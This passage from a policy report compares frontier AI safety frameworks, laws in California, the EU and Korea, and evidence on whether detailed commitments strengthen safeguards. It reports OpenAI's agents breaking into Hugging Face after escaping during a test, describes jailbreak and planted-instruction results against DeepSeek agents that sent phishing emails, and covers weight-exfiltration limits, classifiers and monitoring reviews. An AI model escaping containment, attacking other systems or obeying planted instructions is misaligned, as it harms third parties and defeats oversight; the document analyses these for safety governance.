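But selling services doesn't force a company to drop rules for models. Microsoft and Amazon offer other companies' models to their cloud customers, and Google builds AI into its search engine, yet all three have capability thresholds for the models they develop. Naver also develops its own models, such as HyperCLOVA X, so its business explains what it added in 2026 better than what it removed.

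### Distance from the frontier

A developer whose models lag behind the best may see little point in detailed safeguards, because users could get the same help elsewhere. The European Union applies similar reasoning to security. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) exempts a model from all its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain very little by stealing such a model. But the exemption doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and a specialised biology model could be weaker than a public model in general yet stronger in the one area that matters. The exemption also covers more models each time someone publishes the weights of a better one.

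Distance from the frontier may well have influenced Cohere and Naver, although neither gives it as a reason. It doesn't explain why G42 described two levels of protection that no threshold yet triggers, or why Magic, a small developer, committed to halting its work if a numerical condition was met. It also doesn't explain the differences among the leading developers. Anthropic's policy became less detailed on security as the company's models became more capable, and Google's framework gives concrete measures only as examples.

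Developers behind the frontier could reasonably write very little about safeguards, or they could write a great deal, since ambitious promises require little work until a model comes close to a threshold.

Chinese developers now have a weaker excuse for not naming measures on the grounds that their models are far from having dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

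### What open weights change

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes some safeguards pointless and others more important.

| Safeguard | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Controls against theft | None for that model, though they matter until the day of release |
| Filters on questions and answers | A user can run the model without them |
| Account checks and bans | None on downloaded copies |
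| Training the model to refuse | Remains in the model until someone trains it out |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Remains, unless someone teaches the model the material again |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | Has to happen before release, and can then prevent a bad one |
| Staged release | Postpones the step that nobody can reverse |

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, which a short period of further training can bring out. If the developer filters detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses out of the training data, there is much less to bring out, and an attacker would have to find the missing documents and supply them. But filtering may also make the model worse at legitimate biology, and a well-informed attacker may already have the documents. Samwald and colleagues list data filtering as an example of a safety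 mitigation, but their illustration concerns data that could make a model misstate its own reasoning, not data about weapons.

Before release, a developer can test the effects of hostile fine-tuning by training a copy of its model to stop refusing, or to get better at a harmful task, and then repeating the tests for dangerous abilities. If the copy crosses a threshold that the original seemed to stay below, refusals were the main thing keeping the model safe, and the developer should not publish the weights. The EU Code comes close to requiring such a test. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against attacks that include fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model, and must evaluate whether those safeguards are robust.

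In a staged release, the developer first gives vetted users access through its servers, then widens access if monitoring finds no serious problems. Samwald and colleagues count withholding the weights from download "initially" as one form of staged release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in much the same way.

The Chinese documents in the comparison are all voluntary, so none requires developers to use any of these three safeguards. The industry pledge's checks for poisoned training data protect the model from sabotage but don't remove dangerous knowledge. The Shanghai framework's "controlled deployment" could mean a staged release, among other things. TC260 warns that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms, which is what a test after hostile fine-tuning would measure.

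Open weights can therefore explain why a Chinese text might include little about theft, but not why it would lack a threshold. A developer that cannot recall a model once it is published has more need of a clear rule about when to publish. The explanation also doesn't apply to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights the company has not released.

### What California and the European Union require

Legal requirements are the easiest explanation to test, because the legal texts list what a framework must contain. The table compares these texts with the part of South Korea's AI Basic Act that covers the most advanced AI.

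| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models are among the most advanced | Those that train state-of-the-art AI with at least 10²⁶ operations, if it could widely affect life, safety or basic rights |
| Mitigations | How the developer applies them after assessing a model against its thresholds, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use | A high-level description of what each risk tier requires | A process for ranking risks, approving mitigations and checking the result |
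| Weight security | Practices that protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders | A stated set of attackers, and listed controls or equivalents | No separate duty |
| Who receives the details | The public, with some redactions | The EU's AI Office | The science ministry |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers ten topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" weight security, and a vague approach can meet that requirement. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the company has followed its framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a loose one because it is easier to break. The resulting incentive to use vague wording is an inference from the law's structure, and no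 developer has given it as a reason.

Secrecy is a weak reason for vagueness under the same law, because developers may redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity if they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They could publish a list of controls with some details redacted instead of a general paragraph. Lawmakers had considered stronger checks, but according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

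The EU Code is far more concrete about security. Signatories must name the attackers they mean to resist and either adopt the listed controls or achieve the same objectives in another way. The controls include:

- an internal register of every device and place where the weights are stored;
- encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys held in a dedicated chip;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs may reach the weights;
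- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access.

Yet a signatory's framework needs only a high-level description of its measures. The signatory puts the full account in a separate Model Report for the AI Office. A company could therefore have to give the AI Office a detailed list while its framework stays general.

OpenAI published its second framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code. The framework names security controls, such as encrypted weights and staff screening, that are also on the Code's list, and it uses SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. It is much vaguer about deployment safeguards, for which the Code gives only examples. This suggests that a company writing for a regulator will be about as specific as the regulator's own list.

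This can't explain why G42's framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are among the more specific texts, since both predate the final Code and SB 53. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee detail either. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. G42, Naver, Meta and the main Chinese developers are absent. Cohere could sign without adding a threshold to its framework if none of its models is advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

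### Korea's law and Naver's services

The Korean Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and treats advanced models and risky services separately. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that developers of advanced models must identify risks with methods such as red-teaming, update their assessments every quarter and report serious incidents within 24 hours. They must also send their documentation to the ministry within three months of finding that a model qualifies as advanced. Eichen mentions no duty to set capability thresholds or publish a framework, so a company could comply without giving outsiders anything to compare.

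These rules are also still unsettled. In August 2026, BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, asked the ministry to postpone a draft notice on how to carry them out. It complained that the draft left unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to the finished system that uses it. The answer determines whether a company like Naver should write about its model, HyperCLOVA X, or its shopping agent. According to Eichen, the ministry promised not to impose fines for the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won.

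The part of the Act about services is clearer and probably matters more to Naver. It defines "high-impact AI" by field of use, and the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and loans. Naver's "special domain" follows this definition, and nothing on the list resembles a general chatbot that helps someone make a weapon.

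Naver names the Act as one reason for its new approach, but the law didn't require it to drop its quarterly evaluations or its rule against deploying some systems. Under the law, Naver's strictest category also covers very little. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that, according to the government, no domestic service yet counted as high-impact. Unless Naver applies the term more broadly than the government does, the only cell of its matrix with a duty that outsiders could check was empty when the law took effect.

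## Do more specific frameworks lead to stronger safeguards?

A specific framework probably led to stronger safeguards in at least one case, Anthropic's filters against weapons questions, but the evidence comes mostly from the company. OpenAI, however, had one of the most detailed frameworks of any developer when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR thinks the risk from Anthropic's models was low that summer, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of a framework's wording from the effects of a developer's money, staff and general caution.

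### Why detail might help

People can tell when a company breaks a precise rule, even slightly. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. If it had promised only to test "regularly", it would have had no missed deadline to disclose. Anthropic also disclosed that it had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right about the three-day delay.

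Detailed frameworks also help staff plan. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes how in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). To make its models hard to jailbreak, Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems and keep them cheap to run. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Partners that host the models on other platforms had to run the same filters. The people involved had different managers, priorities and ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a written goal, only some of them would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority, and the filters would have been weak.

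A third benefit is that a precise promise is harder for a company to reinterpret once keeping it becomes expensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main point of Anthropic's old safety levels was to bind the company, or at least force it to admit when it had not done what it promised. In press coverage that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR raised a similar concern, warning that losing fixed thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

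A company can still rewrite a precise promise, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause. Precision only makes the change easier to see.

### Why detail might hurt

Rules written early can turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's list of changes to its own policy shows. The three-month interval between tests led teams to test often instead of testing well, so the company extended it to six months. The first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for them. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin below the next danger level, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence.

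Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking. Karnofsky warns that people who consider a required measure unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. Much of the extra work falls on the employees who care most about safety, and it can take them away from more useful projects. The problem gets worse if crossing a threshold triggers a very expensive duty, because the company has a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold. According to GovAI, this was part of Anthropic's case for changing the policy.

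The remaining worry is that published controls help attackers. *The Operational Security Failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems will learn from published security protocols during training, and that a dangerous system could then use that knowledge to stay hidden. It recommends that Anthropic stop publishing such protocols and control who receives them.

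Some details would help an attacker more than others. A thief gains little from knowing that two employees must approve access to the weights, since most thieves would expect something similar. Knowing exactly how much traffic sets off an alarm would be far more useful. Anthropic made roughly this distinction when it described its new safeguards in 2025, naming the main ones but withholding the specific weapons scenarios that worried it most. The essay's argument therefore supports leaving some numbers and scenarios out of a framework, but it doesn't justify a framework that names no controls.

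### Anthropic's argument and its critics

Anthropic says in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. So instead of listing controls for future models, Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that their models are safe.

The policy's short history gives this some support. In February 2026 the threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, which are quite different. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. In July it revised the threshold again, so that it isn't crossed when AI tools greatly speed up research but progress stays level because something else slows it down. The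 company writes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also admits that an argument one company considers strong may look weak to another. It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, and it hopes its own recommendations will become more specific over time.

Until such bodies exist, Anthropic judges its own arguments, which is Mowshowitz's main objection. He writes that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough. A reader who trusts Anthropic to judge itself fairly may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. He accepts that nobody can know all the right limits in advance, but thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't name any. He also concedes that giving the decision to a government is risky, because the government could use a veto over releases as leverage.

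Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, defends the change. He thinks setting sharp thresholds years ahead proved extremely hard, and that the original approach distorted the company's priorities. He also makes the good point that voluntary policies let companies discover bad rules before those rules become law. But he acknowledges with regret that Anthropic and many of its staff, including himself, made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

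Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first negative about Anthropic's policy change but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used an escape clause in the old policy, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

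They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. A company can make specific commitments about people, money and approvals without having to predict which technical controls will work in 2028.

Anthropic's argument is convincing for distant capabilities but weak for present ones. The security controls that the policy mentions without naming are for known chemical and biological weapons, and they have been in place since May 2025. Uncertainty about the future can't explain why Anthropic didn't name them, especially as it had already described many of them publicly.

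### What Anthropic built in May 2025

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

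The deployment standard required an outcome, robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse, and listed seven criteria. Anthropic matched its measures to each criterion.

| Criterion | What Anthropic put in place |
|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Advice from biosecurity experts at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere |
| Defence in depth | Real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, a bug bounty, and a watch on forums and black markets for jailbreaks |
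| Red-teaming | Simulated attacks during research and before launch, then through the bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Retraining the classifiers on AI-generated variants of each new jailbreak, within days to weeks |
| Monitoring | The slower monitoring, the bug bounty and the watch for jailbreaks |
| Trusted users | Exemptions for vetted organisations, which Anthropic continues to monitor |
| Third-party environments | The same classifiers and access rules wherever partners host the model |

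Most of the protection comes from classifiers, which are separate models that read users' questions and the main model's answers as they appear and block the prohibited ones. To train them, Anthropic wrote down which uses are prohibited, borderline and clearly fine, and had a model generate example conversations of each type. The classifiers are meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which work on question after question, because making a weapon takes a long series of answers. A user who extracts one widely available fact, such as the formula for sarin, has not defeated the system.

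At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and this gap was not apparent from the policy alone.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls to protect model weights, including a requirement that two people approve access and a list of the only programs that staff computers may run. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes a second and more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the defenders time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of these limits "preliminary".

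Anthropic's list of planned safeguards, published seven months earlier, included approval by several people, approved software and classifiers, but not limits on outgoing data. If Anthropic had made that list a fixed requirement, it could have met every item without building the control it later singled out. But RAND had recommended limits on outgoing data in 2024, so a better list was possible at the time.

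Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a policy very much like the one it had. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He considers the record on security mixed, because the focus on model weights may have drawn attention from duller improvements that would have protected the whole company. He has an obvious interest in the policy's reputation, but his praise for the old version is somewhat credible because he was also arguing for replacing much of it.

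The standard behind this success set an outcome and a list of criteria but did not name classifiers, and the company had to meet it before launching any model that needed it. The next level, ASL-4, had no such detail. Karnofsky recalls that its goals felt "daunting and abstract" and that the earlier urgency disappeared. The comparison suggests that a framework needs enough detail for staff to know when they have finished, but not necessarily a list of technical measures. However, the two levels differed in difficulty, so the missing detail may not be the main reason for the loss of urgency.

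Outside testers then found weaknesses that the written criteria could not have revealed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before the company deployed them. Their findings helped Anthropic strengthen the classifiers.

### The change to the security standard

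On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. Until then, the standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic's reasons for relaxing the standard were sound enough for the weapons threat, but it made the change a week before it had to comply. The timing makes it look as though Anthropic fitted the standard to its existing security, and Mowshowitz complains that the company changed its requirements when they became inconvenient.

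Karnofsky's account suggests a less deliberate explanation. Staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought that even technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, a standard he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the final text required weaker safeguards than the company had already built.

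Clearer wording in 2024 might have prevented the confusion, but the detail in the policy also exposed the retreat. Anthropic changed a footnote and recorded the change in its log, so anyone could compare the old and new lists of excluded attackers. If the policy had promised only "appropriate" security, Anthropic could have lowered its security goal without changing the text.

### An exact number that asks for little

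xAI's framework shows that a commitment can be perfectly precise and still demand very little. Before deploying a model, the company requires it to give dishonest answers in less than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK benchmark. MASK first establishes what a model believes, by asking it neutrally, and then puts it under pressure to say something else. An answer counts as dishonest if the model contradicts its own belief.

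Unlike a vague pledge, the limit specifies the test, the pass mark and the deadline, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the measurement. But a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would pass. MASK is designed to get models to lie, so a 49 percent failure rate doesn't mean the model lies half the time in ordinary use. It is still a poor result for a company that uses the score as a sign of whether people can keep control of the model. A stricter limit of 1 in 10 would have been just as easy to check.

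The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes another weakness of published benchmarks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). When a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model has become safer or has been trained to do well on them. Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young to support much of the current talk about auditing safety. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. xAI's limit is an exception in form, but it shows that an easily verified claim can reveal little about danger.

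### The break-in at Hugging Face

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was more than a year old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It had provisions for theft of a model, misuse by customers and misaligned models inside the company, but none of them covered the break-in. The rules for customers did not yet apply because the models were unreleased. The security practices mainly protected OpenAI's systems from attackers, but here OpenAI's own models attacked another company. The provision on misaligned models was the most relevant, and its suggested measures included limits on internet access. But it only required safeguards to be in place before large-scale internal use, and the models escaped during a test.

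OpenAI had therefore specified roughly the right measure, but for a later stage. A better trigger might also have failed, because the company had misjudged what the models could do. Before July, an auditor checking OpenAI's list of security practices could have found most of them in place, including isolated workloads, and missed the gap.

Detail may still have made a difference. OpenAI's list may have prevented thefts that nobody heard about, and a company with a vaguer framework might have had the same accident and learned less from it. But OpenAI published its most specific rule, the one on monitoring, a month after the break-in.

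### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's newer policy relies on regular Risk Reports instead of advance lists of controls. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on numbered claims of varying strength. Anthropic considers its models "unlikely" to have strong abilities to act covertly and "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. It thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

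Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

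METR's review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The review is still directly relevant to the value of written safeguards. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, its safety record is little evidence of how good its safeguards are, and the next model may be able to do more.

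A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't easily settle the question themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. The company said the redactions protected information that could help other developers advance faster.

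A framework can therefore promise a detailed account of its safeguards while the public still has to rely on a few people who have seen the evidence. METR could at least state its conclusions freely and disclose that the redactions mattered.

### Testing models from developers without detailed texts

Testers can also ignore the documents and attack the models. The largest US government comparison of this kind is the *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tested Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Two of its safety results stand out:

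- When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The US models used for comparison complied with 8 percent.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had planted in their tasks. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

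CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it isn't a neutral judge of Chinese products. It also ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so it tested the safeguards trained into the models and not any filters on DeepSeek's website. This is a fair test of an open-weight model, since an attacker can do the same.

The result is consistent with DeepSeek's written commitments. The December 2024 pledge set no pass mark for testing, so DeepSeek could have released R1-0528 in May 2025 without breaking the pledge, even if it had seen nearly every jailbreak succeed against the model.

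The frameworks' wording does not explain the whole gap, though. The US companies had more money for safety work, and keeping their models closed gave them more control over how people used the models. Refusal rates also vary a lot under a single framework, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra showed.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers more Chinese developers and tracks them over time. Its risk index combines a model's capability in a dangerous field with its performance on safety tests, such as refusing harmful requests. The severalfold rise that Concordia AI reported in August 2026 could therefore reflect greater capabilities, weaker safeguards or both. For example, a model that refuses as often as its predecessor still gets a worse score if it is much better at hacking. Readers need the separate safety scores to tell whether safeguards have weakened.

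Neither kind of test reveals how well a company guards its unreleased weights or whether it would stop training a model it considered dangerous, because a company can break those commitments without affecting the model's answers. Tests are most useful when a company's framework commits it to a result that testers can check. G42, for example, says that even a determined user should not be able to get reliable weapons advice through jailbreaks. If testers got such advice in most of their attempts, G42 would have failed to meet its own standard. The same finding about a Naver service would show that the service was unsafe, but not that Naver had broken a promise.

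Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite may offer a better test of whether wording matters. The company removed much of the policy's detail but, as GovAI notes, kept its existing protections. If government testers repeat the same attacks on its classifiers over the next few years, they can see whether the protections remain as strong now that the policy requires less.
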